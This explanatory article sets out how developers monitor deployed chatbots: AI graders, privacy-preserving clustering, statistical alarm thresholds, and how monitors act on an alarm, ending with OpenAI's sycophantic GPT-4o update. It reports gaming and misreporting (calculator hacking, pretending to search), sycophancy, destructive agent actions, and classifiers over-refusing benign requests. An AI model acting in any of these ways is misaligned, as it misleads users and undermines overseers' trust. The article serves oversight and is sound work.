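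The announcement gives another example of how far results on difficult prompts can differ from those in live use. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped from 73% with the August version of GPT-5 to 8% with the new one, a fall of 89%. In challenging conversations from live traffic, OpenAI estimated a fall of 65%.

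### What people should read

Graders have to learn what counts as a failure from people, and people disagree about it. When psychiatrists and psychologists judged ChatGPT's replies to users in serious distress, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A grader with 90% sensitivity catches 90% of the cases that one group of people labelled as failures, and another group might have labelled many of the cases differently.

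Even where experts agree, a grader can apply the wrong standard for a good answer. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. Early versions of its AI grader agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. These versions marked the chatbot down for admitting uncertainty, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated India's own medical guidelines as mistakes. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers gave the grader the guideline passages the chatbot had used and asked whether they supported each claim.

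People should read some of the replies the grader passes as well as those it flags. A team that reads only flagged replies will find the false flags but not the problems the grader missed. A reasonable reading list might include every flag for a severe failure, a share of the minor ones, user complaints, and a small random selection of unflagged replies. Teams shouldn't fix the proportions in advance, because they depend on what reviewers find in each source.

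Cases where two graders disagree are also worth reading. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second score, in which a Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, as well as combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material. But this method treats the second model as correct, so it can't reveal errors that both systems make.

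### How a new kind of failure gets its own category

The satay recipe isn't false and it isn't dangerous for most people, so it fits badly into categories such as "invented facts" or "harmful instructions". A grader with only those categories will probably pass it or misclassify it.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, tested on conversations generated by a program. An AI grader could mark the agent down for misunderstanding the customer's intent, for the wrong brand voice, or for poor personalisation. It could also add a free-text note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and it scored 113 of them as problems of brand voice, the loosest category. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have missed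 the suspected ordering bugs and concluded that the agent's tone was at fault.

A new category usually begins with notes like these. A reviewer who reads the woman's complaint writes that the chatbot forgot an allergy. Another finds a chatbot recommending a steep hike to someone who had mentioned a broken ankle. Once several such notes have accumulated, the team can do the following:

1. Define the category, for example "ignores a safety-relevant fact that the user gave earlier", with cases that count and cases that don't. (If the woman has since said that her son will be away, satay is fine.)
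2. Have people label a set of conversations and measure how often the grader agrees with them.
3. Run the new grader on older conversations, as far as the developer still has them and may use them.

The last step is easy to skip, but without it the new category has no baseline. The rate would appear to jump from zero on the day the team added the category, even if the chatbot had been forgetting allergies for a year.

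Having too many categories can make scoring less consistent. Jha and colleagues began with four broad criteria and split them into 13 after experts complained about problems that didn't fit. The 13 overlapped too much to score consistently, so they ended up with eight. After every change, the team should run the old and new graders side by side for a while to keep its figures comparable.

### When one reply is not enough

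A grader that sees only the satay recipe can't tell that anything is wrong. The recipe is wrong because of something the woman wrote twelve messages earlier, so someone has to read the whole conversation. Similarly, one of the test customers in *Catching One in Five* announced a dairy allergy when items were already in the cart and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway.

Zhang and colleagues found that automated checks missed most failures of this kind. In one batch of conversations, the pass-or-fail check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people identified. In a batch of 100, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed. It did better with faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language.

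The zero is weak evidence against AI graders, because the pass-or-fail check didn't use the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The grader had often described the problem in its notes, but nothing was set up to act on them. The study covers a single product and comes from the company that makes it, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere. It still shows that a grader can detect a failure that never appears on the developer's dashboard.

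Long conversations also deserve separate attention because the chatbot itself may behave worse in them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep ChatGPT's safeguards reliable in long conversations, and research into what should happen when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. In that case, a reviewer would need to see both chats together rather than one complete conversation.

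Reading every conversation in full would be slow, and most would be uneventful. A developer can give graders the whole conversation and reserve human readers for conversations where context is likely to matter, such as very long ones, ones with several mild flags, and ones that draw on memory. The grader's instructions should also ask about the whole conversation, since a grader given 40 messages and a question about the last one may ignore the other 39.

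### A weekly review at a health chatbot

MATRI, the chatbot that Jha and colleagues studied, launched on WhatsApp in January 2026. It sends an expert-written message to people with signs of an emergency and answers other questions from approved medical guidelines. In tests, it had failed to recognise the urgency in 31 of 270 queries that called for urgent care. Most of the 31 required a doctor the same day rather than immediately.

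Each week, the team filters the live conversations, removes duplicates, and separates real questions from greetings and thanks. Reviewers then consider four things:

- **The form of the message.** It may be a complete question, a fragment or an answer to something the chatbot asked.
- **The topic**, in broad categories.
- **Safety.** Reviewers look for missed emergencies and also for needless ones, because sending healthy women to hospital causes anxiety and wastes care.
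- **Technical faults**, such as wrong calculations, ignored context, failures to find the right guideline and slow replies.

They also write down recurring patterns, keep representative examples and recommend changes to the system. The team changed the procedure as it found new kinds of failure.

Jha and colleagues used the review to find failures and were careful not to calculate an overall rate of accuracy or safety from it. The risk labels weren't clinicians' verdicts. The paper also doesn't report how many failures the review found, so readers can't judge how well it worked.

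Weekly review is sensible for a service of this size. About 15,000 people whom the researchers had assigned to MATRI sent roughly 17,000 substantive messages in their first two weeks, and a small team could read most of them. However, a weekly review may find a missed emergency too late. If the chatbot tells somebody on Monday that heavy bleeding can wait, a review on Friday may help later patients but not that person. In the first weeks after a launch, it would probably be better to check possible emergencies every day and leave the other messages for the weekly review.

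### Monitoring by capability

A hospital may use one language model for many jobs, each with too little traffic to reveal a rare fault. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the abilities these jobs share, such as summarising, translating or refusing unsafe requests, instead of monitoring each job separately.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves something out in each job, but not often enough to attract attention. When the hospital pools the outputs from all three jobs, it finds that the omissions happen when the input exceeds a certain length, and it can fix all three by shortening the input first.

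Combining the jobs can make a real increase easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose each of the three jobs normally produces four omissions a month, and in one month each produces eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more in a single job about 5% of the time, but it would produce 24 or more across all three, instead of the usual 12, only about 0.15% of the time.

Pooling can also hide a problem. If one job has 10 omissions and the other two have their usual four each, the total is 18. Chance would produce a total of 18 or more about 6% of the time, but it would produce 10 or more omissions in one job less than 1% of the time. A hospital should therefore check both the pooled total and the count for each job.

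Kellogg and colleagues propose this approach but do not report a trial of it. There is not yet an agreed, complete list of capabilities, and pooling also requires every department to log its use of the model in the same way. They suggest that AI graders screen outputs frequently and people review the flagged cases, and they accept that very risky uses will still need separate monitoring. The idea carries over fairly naturally to a general chatbot. Forgetting a peanut allergy and forgetting a broken ankle are failures on different topics, but they may have the same cause.

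### What privacy tools show and conceal

Users might not want a stranger to read what they tell a chatbot about their families, so companies have tried to learn from conversations without having people read them. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

In Clio, a Claude model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants to do, and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar answers into clusters, and another model writes a title and summary for each one. Clio then discards clusters with too few people or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information. An analyst might see a cluster called "plan children's parties", but not the individual conversations in it. In 2024, running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

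Clio can reveal patterns that can't be seen in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues report that it found a network of accounts working together to manipulate search engines, all asking for keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In October 2024, Anthropic launched a Claude model that could operate a computer, and afterwards used Clio to look for problems it hadn't thought to test for. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

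Anthropic relaxes its privacy protections for safety investigations. It omits the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated employees may read the conversations flagged for breaking the rules. This is reasonable, since stopping an abusive account requires knowing which one it is, but it means the strongest privacy claims apply to research and not to enforcement.

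Clusters are bad at showing rare events because a single case of extreme misuse or one forgotten allergy doesn't form a cluster. They are also unsuitable for measuring prevalence, as Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges. If the set question is what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong even in good ones. The cluster titles then tend to exaggerate, and may label agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends counting cases with a classifier that has fixed categories, and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

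In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders use the tool for the first time. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations, and Anthropic withheld one whole set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected that a prompt was badly worded.

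Privacy protections make the tools less accurate, and they don't guarantee privacy. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of the system and artificial medical chats, that private details can still leak through layered protections of this kind. A developer that relies mostly on summaries will still need a few trained people to read a small number of full conversations under strict controls, because it can't check its graders otherwise.

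Whatever tools a developer uses, it will miss much of the traffic. The Stanford, Oxford and METR studies included no business customers, who may use a model for very different work. An employer that monitors its official chatbot won't see what staff do on their personal accounts. If people download a model's weights and run it on their own machines, its developer usually receives no conversations and can't withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

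## Deciding when a change in the figures is an alarm

A team that counts failures must also decide how large a rise justifies an alarm. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that these complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and it then found three separate infrastructure faults. Willison (2025) quotes the company's status page, which dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September.

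A lower threshold for investigating would probably have shortened the detection delay. It would also have caused more false alarms in other months, and people who answer enough false alarms start to ignore the real ones. A team can reduce both the delay and the false alarms only by collecting more data or making better use of the data it has.

### Six cases in 100,000 turns

Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 and then measured 35.2. Suppose a team had set an alarm for it before the launch, knowing only the forecast. The team grades turns in batches of 100,000 and counts the cases in each batch separately.

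If the forecast is right and the cases are independent, the number of cases in a batch follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *x* cases is

e^(−1.7) × 1.7^*x* ÷ *x*!

Adding this up for zero to five cases gives 99.2%. Six or more cases would therefore occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, so six can serve as the threshold. The table compares it with a lower and a higher one:

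| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm per batch | Average turns to reach it at 35.2 per 100,000 | Chance of an alarm per batch at 3.4 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cases | 9.3% | 11,000 | 44% |
| 6 cases | 0.8% | 17,000 | 13% |
| 8 cases | 0.04% | 23,000 | 2% |

The choice of threshold is difficult mainly for small changes. Raising it from four to eight makes false alarms about 240 times rarer. For a change as large as the real one, this delays the alarm by some 11,000 turns, which a popular chatbot handles within minutes. But if the rate has only doubled, to 3.4, a team using the higher threshold will miss the change in almost every batch.

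A fall in the figures can also justify an alarm, because the grader or the log may have stopped working. One batch with no cases is weak evidence of a fault, since it happens 18% of the time at the forecast rate. Three in a row would happen only 0.6% of the time.

### Many categories and repeated checks

OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. If each category has an independent 0.8% chance of a false alarm per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a check is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. A team that checks a fresh batch every day for 30 days makes 600 comparisons and should expect about five false alarms.

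The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories, each is allowed a 0.04% chance of a false alarm instead of 0.8%. For calculator hacking, this raises the threshold from six to eight. The table shows how much harder this makes it to detect a change if the rate has only doubled.

Some standard tools do much worse than 15%. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that had not changed. The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 records. With 200 records it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none. Its usual threshold is not adjusted for sample size, so small batches look abnormal because they are small. Singh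 also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms in the other detectors, but the detailed results list the same numbers with and without it. The software may have applied a correction both times.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, faced this problem on a much larger scale. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial model services and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first words. Over more than four months, this came to roughly 375,000 hourly checks, or 42.8 years of observation. A rule with a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced thousands of alarms, so they reported a change only if their measure exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and also passed a fixed minimum. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes. It is crude, and nobody knows how many smaller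 changes it missed, but it kept the list short enough for people to examine.

All these probabilities account for chance but not for errors in the forecasts. If a team had given each of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 a threshold with a 0.8% chance of a false alarm, about six categories would typically have raised an alarm in the first batch, judging by the live rates. One of them is claims of real-world experiences, such as a chatbot saying that it has eaten at a restaurant. The forecast was 15.4 per 100,000 turns and the live rate was 34.5, but the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, had been 49.0. The alarm would therefore have drawn attention to a behaviour that had become less common, which is another reason to keep the previous model's rate next to the forecast.

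Repeated checks make false alarms more likely even when the team looks at a single category and keeps adding to the same sample. Each check is another opportunity for a striking result to appear by chance, and the team stops at the first one. Someone who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals on a growing sample, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. With enough checks, a false alarm becomes practically certain. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, traditional confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. A monitoring team doesn't choose one, because it checks continually and acts when a result stands out.

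### Methods built for repeated checks

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the **sequential probability ratio test** in the 1940s. It compares two rates, such as the forecast of *r*₀ = 1.7 per 100,000 turns and a higher rate the team would want to detect, *r*₁ = 3.4. After every turn, the team calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at the higher rate than at the lower one. Each new case doubles this ratio, because cases are twice as common at the higher rate. Every 100,000 turns also multiply it by e^(−1.7), or about 0.18, because 1.7 more cases would be expected at the higher rate.

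The test stops when the ratio reaches either of two limits. If the team accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a doubled rate, it raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90 and accepts the forecast when the ratio falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1. The test takes about 430,000 turns on average if the forecast is right and about 600,000 if the rate has doubled. A test with a fixed sample would need about 1.1 million turns for the same error rates. At the real rate of 35.2, Wald's test would raise the alarm after about 21,000 turns.

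The test suits a decision that has to be reached, such as whether to expand a staged release. It suits continuous monitoring less well, because a model can behave as forecast for a month and then change when somebody edits the system prompt. If the team lets the test keep running, the quiet month counts as evidence against a change, and new cases have to outweigh that evidence before the test raises an alarm.

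The **cumulative sum chart**, which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by forgetting good news. The team keeps a running score:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + new cases − *k*)

where

*k* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ ln(*r*₁/*r*₀)

For rates of 1.7 and 3.4 cases per 100,000 turns, *k* is 1.7 ÷ 0.693, or about 2.45. The formula for *k* comes from Wald's ratio, whose logarithm after *x* cases in *n* batches is *x* ln(*r*₁/*r*₀) − *n*(*r*₁ − *r*₀). Dividing this by ln(*r*₁/*r*₀) gives *x* − *nk*. The score tends to fall by 0.75 per batch at the forecast rate and rise by 0.95 at the doubled rate. Because it can't fall below zero, a month with few cases can't build up a negative score that would offset later cases.

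Here is an invented run of six batches, with an alarm when *S* reaches 6:

| Batch | New cases | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.65 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.20 |

No batch contained six cases, so the simple threshold would have stayed silent. The chart raises an alarm because four batches in a row were somewhat high. If the team updates the score after every turn, the two rules compare as follows:

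| | Six cases in one batch | Cumulative sum reaches 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns between false alarms | 12.5 million | 14 million |
| Average turns to detect a doubled rate | 750,000 | 520,000 |
| Average turns to detect a rate of 35.2 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

The chart detects a doubling much sooner, with slightly fewer false alarms. It detects the enormous change a little later, because it needs a seventh case. A team that worries about both can run both rules, but it will get more false alarms.

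Whether 14 million turns between false alarms is long enough depends on how many turns the team grades. A team that grades 100,000 turns a day would have a false alarm every five months or slightly less, on average, but one that grades ten million would have one every day and a half. Raising the limit by one case roughly doubles the interval. A team that monitors 20 categories would need a limit of 10 or 11 to keep false alarms as rare across all of them as they were for one. Detecting a doubled rate would then take about a million turns instead of 520,000, while detecting a rate of 35.2 would take only about 13,000 more turns.

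The chart is also sensitive to errors in the forecast. If the true rate is 1.5 times the forecast, a typical error for OpenAI's simulations, the chart will raise an alarm after about 1.4 million turns on average. Once people have read the cases and decided that the measured rate is acceptable, the team should make it the new baseline. Someone should make this decision explicitly, because a slow deterioration can go unnoticed if software updates the baseline automatically.

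Other **tests are valid at any stopping time**, so the team may look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. One such test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the forecast at fair odds. Each case of calculator hacking doubles the money, and every 100,000 turns reduce it by 82%. (The amount in pounds is Wald's ratio again.) If the forecast is right, the gambler can't expect to profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of *ever* reaching £100 is at most 1%. The team therefore raises the alarm at £100. At a rate of 35.2, this usually happens with the eighth case, after about 23,000 turns.

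A cumulative sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm, while the gambler has at least a 99% chance of never raising one. However, the gambler is slow to detect a change that comes late. After a million turns at the forecast rate, the gambler's fortune is typically about half a penny, so it must double seven or eight times just to get back to the original pound. The team can give the gambler a new pound every week, but each week then adds another 1% chance of a false alarm.

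In the first weeks after a launch, a cumulative sum chart seems the better default for most behaviours. Checking a false alarm may take no more than ten minutes, enough to read seven conversations. But if the alarm automatically withdraws the model, a guarantee against ever withdrawing it by mistake matters more.

### Trials on language models

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested a monitoring method that remains valid no matter when monitoring stops. They used it on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a correct label and 15 that only another AI model had marked. It estimated the error rate from that model's marks and corrected the estimate by comparing the marks with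 the correct labels where both were available.

The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280, and the alarm came at around step 500. A monitor that used only the correct labels raised the alarm at around step 530. The average alarm came earlier with better graders, at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. The false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

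The guarantee held, but the monitor took 220 steps to detect that the model had passed the limit, and the AI's marks shortened the delay by only about 30 steps. Part of the delay arises because the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so the 200 good steps at the start dilute the bad ones that follow. A sudden failure in a model's third month would take much longer to detect. The experiment also concerned wrong answers, which are common, and its target of 15% is far more lenient than 0.8%. It therefore gives little evidence of how well the method would work for a behaviour as rare as calculator hacking.

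*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measured the trade-off within single solutions to mathematical problems. Monitors that compared a score with one fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More elaborate monitors, based on the same idea as the gambler, caught more wrong solutions, but much later. One of them also exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate with one model, although it was designed not to.

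Evidence from real products is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 publications that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The mathematics of these alarm rules is solid, but their advantage for a chatbot with millions of users is mostly inferred from theory and simulations.

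### Changed users or a changed model

An alarm shows that the rate has risen, but not why. A rise has more possible causes in a chatbot than in most software. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists users' prompts, the model, the document retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy.

Suppose that 5% of turns ask for a sum and that nearly all calculator hacking happens there. The overall rate can then rise from 1.7 to 6.2 per 100,000 turns in two very different ways:

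| | Share of turns that ask for a sum | Cases per 100,000 such turns | Cases per 100,000 other turns | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 5% | 30 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Users change | 20% | 30 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Model changes | 5% | 120 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

The change in the second row may reflect the start of the school year. The alarm is real, because more people are getting misleading answers, but restoring the previous version of the model may not help, though it probably would in the third row.

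Comparing rates within groups, as the table does, is the easiest way to tell the two apart. This takes more data than comparing overall rates. At the forecast rates, 100,000 turns contain only about 1.5 cases among the requests for sums, so a team may need several batches before it can draw any conclusion about that group. The groups also have to separate requests that the model handles differently. If users move from easy sums to hard ones, the rate for sums as a whole will rise even though the model handles each sum exactly as before.

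Figures for separate groups can also reveal changes that an overall figure hides. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on secure AI, recommends tracking performance separately by characteristics such as age and gender. It cites research by Kore and colleagues in which overall accuracy did not reveal a large shift in the data during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a detector that analysed the data directly did.

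*Fixed test prompts* prevent changes in what users ask from affecting the comparison. The team sends the same questions every day, and if the answers change by more than chance allows, something in the system has changed. Because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, repeat each prompt many times and compare the shares of the different answers. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If a chatbot used to search properly 90% of the time and pretend to search 10%, and the shares are now 70% and 30%, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2. They acknowledge that the measure can't show whether a change is for the better, and that rare answers may never appear in the sample. A team looking for calculator hacking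 should therefore choose questions that often provoke it.

Some prompts are far more sensitive to changes in a model than others. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts to which a model is equally likely to respond with either of two first words, so that even a tiny change in the model makes one word more likely. They monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days, sending up to five such prompts three times a day. They counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. This rule protects against temporary disturbances but delays confirmation by four days. They found eight changes. A provider's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different model.

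Such a test shows that something changed, and people then have to find out what and whether it matters. It can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. At their peak in 2025, Claude's faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A set of fifteen test requests would then have had a 93% chance of including at least one affected request. When the faults affected only 1% of requests, the chance would have been 14%.

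The most informative method is to run the old and new versions side by side on the same conversations. OpenAI used a version of this method to find out why its forecasts had failed. After an alarm, a team can have both versions answer conversations from before and after the rise. If both misbehave more on the recent conversations, the users have changed. If only the new version misbehaves, and it does so on the earlier conversations too, the model is the more likely cause. If neither shows the rise, the team should suspect something the replay leaves out, such as a live tool or a faulty server.

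A system that keeps learning while in use makes this harder, because the version that misbehaved yesterday may no longer exist, so the team would have to save copies regularly. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends sequential tests to models that update themselves, by judging each output from whichever version produced it. The team can then tell whether the versions are getting worse over time, but not which update caused the decline.

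### Clustered cases and late labels

The threshold of six assumes that cases are independent, which they often aren't. One person may repeat a request until it works, or an agent may make the same mistake in a loop. If every affected conversation contains three cases of calculator hacking, the forecast of 1.7 cases corresponds to about 0.57 conversations, and two such conversations are enough to reach six cases. This happens by chance about 11% of the time, compared with 0.8% if cases are independent.

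The usual solution is to count affected conversations or users instead of turns. In this example, four affected conversations in a batch would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. Users may not be independent either, because 50 people may copy the same trick from a screenshot. Statistically this is closer to one event than to 50, but a trick that is spreading is still a good reason for an alarm. Before deciding, somebody should read the cases and check whether they share a user, a wording or a time of day.

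Labels can also arrive late. A grader may flag a reply within seconds, while a person confirms it two days later. If the team plots confirmed cases by the date of the conversation, the latest days will look better than they were. When reviewers have finished only half of yesterday's randomly ordered queue, the expected number of confirmed cases at the forecast rate is 0.85 per 100,000 turns instead of 1.7. The team should lower *k* in the same proportion and update the score when the remaining labels arrive.

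Waiting for complete labels would waste the speed of the alarm rules. At a rate of 35.2, a chatbot with ten million turns a day produces its sixth case in about two and a half minutes, so almost all the delay comes from grading and review. It makes sense to let the grader's flags trigger a provisional alarm that moves the flagged conversations to the front of the reviewers' queue. A separate chart can then track confirmed cases. Zhang and colleagues combine the two kinds of label more formally, with a correction that uses a few reliable labels and many from a machine.

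### When one case is enough

A single case should trigger an alarm, whatever the forecast was, if a chatbot has given someone working instructions for a biological weapon or encouraged a user to attempt suicide. A cumulative sum chart is no help with such events, because it is designed to allow for the possibility that the first few cases are bad luck.

With a threshold of one, most false alarms come from the grader's mistakes, because most flags for a rare failure are false. People therefore have to read each flag promptly, before the team does anything drastic. If only one flag in 100 is real and each takes five minutes to read, the team spends about eight hours on every real case. That is reasonable for a failure that could kill somebody but absurd for an impolite reply, so the list of events with a threshold of one has to be short, and the team should write it before the launch.

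The team can still use charts for milder, more common events that may come before a severe one, such as replies that give part of a dangerous recipe. A rise in these could give a warning while the severe count is still zero.

When a severe failure has occurred only once, the team can infer very little from the count about how common it is. One case in 100,000 turns is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. Narrowing that range would take many more turns, and possibly more victims, so the team has to begin its response before it knows the rate.

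## How monitoring differs from repair after harm

An alarm changes nothing for users until somebody acts on it. A team that has recognised a problem still has to choose a response and carry it out, and people go on receiving bad replies in the meantime. It helps to divide a failure into five intervals:

1. **Exposure** begins when the faulty version reaches users. It ends when the first sign of trouble enters the developer's records, for example as a complaint or a grader's flag.
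2. **Detection** ends when somebody at the company recognises that something is wrong.
3. **Decision** ends when a person with the power to act has chosen what to do.
4. **Containment** ends when users no longer receive the bad output.
5. **Repair** ends when the developer has removed the cause and done what it reasonably can for the people affected.

Monitoring shortens the exposure and detection stages, which together roughly make up the detection delay. A larger sample reveals the first sign of trouble sooner, and a better alarm rule helps people recognize it sooner. Decision, containment and repair are part of remediation.

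Users receive bad output until containment ends, so at a steady failure rate an hour saved in any interval before then prevents the same number of failures. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million turns a day and 35 of every 100,000 contain a certain failure. That is about 146 failures an hour:

| Interval | Hours | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2 | 290 |
| Detection | 10 | 1,460 |
| Decision | 24 | 3,500 |
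| Containment | 6 | 875 |

This developer would prevent about 875 failures by hiring enough reviewers to halve exposure and detection times, and about 3,350 by letting the person on duty decide within an hour instead of waiting for a meeting the next day. A company that already detects failures quickly may therefore gain more from changing who can act than from reading more conversations.

Repair isn't in the table because it begins after the failures have stopped. By then the chatbot has already given about 6,100 bad answers, and restoring an older model doesn't change what people have read or what they did next.

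### Who may act on an alarm

Some monitors can act by themselves. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for businesses that build on its models, describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it takes actions that could have serious consequences, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The monitor can stop the conversation, which reduces the decision interval to almost nothing.

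The monitor reviews the agent's work asynchronously. The agent doesn't wait for approval, so it may finish a quick deletion before the monitor reacts. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and it tells businesses to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

Stopping one conversation by mistake wastes a few minutes of one user's time, but withdrawing a model from everybody by mistake does far more harm, so a person should normally decide whether to withdraw a model. That person doesn't have to be certain. Suppose the team in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that an alarm is real, and that confirming it would take six hours. Suppose also that the previous version has a fault that the new version doesn't share, and that this fault causes 20 equally bad failures an hour.

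Restoring the previous version immediately would prevent 875 failures if the alarm is real, or about 260 on average after allowing for false alarms, and would cause 120 either way. It would therefore be worth doing if the probability that the alarm is real is above about 14% (120 ÷ 875). A team that can restore the old version quickly and with little disruption will often wait too long if it insists on being sure before it acts.

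### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer finding a failure by watching a model in its first days of use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. For the next two days, staff watched early usage, user feedback and other internal signals. By Sunday the 27th they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

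Some users had the flattering model for about five days. Exposure and detection took roughly three of those days, and the decision took less than one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days could have affected many people.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no expected rate to compare the live model against. A shortage of data can't explain the three days, because the behaviour was apparently common. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made them part of the release process.

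Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company's safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide. It also had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them mainly to track progress. In a small trial, real users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and their patterns of use.

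Some expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off. They were experienced model designers whose job was to talk to each new version and judge it. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective remarks justified holding back an update that had done well on every measurement. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

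The measurements agreed partly because they shared a weakness. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and a trial that counts ratings will show this as an improvement. The testers' impressions were valuable because they didn't depend on those ratings.

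The trial also measured immediate reactions. OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's relationship with ChatGPT develops over time. A user may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant, but become suspicious a few days later after hearing the same about four others.

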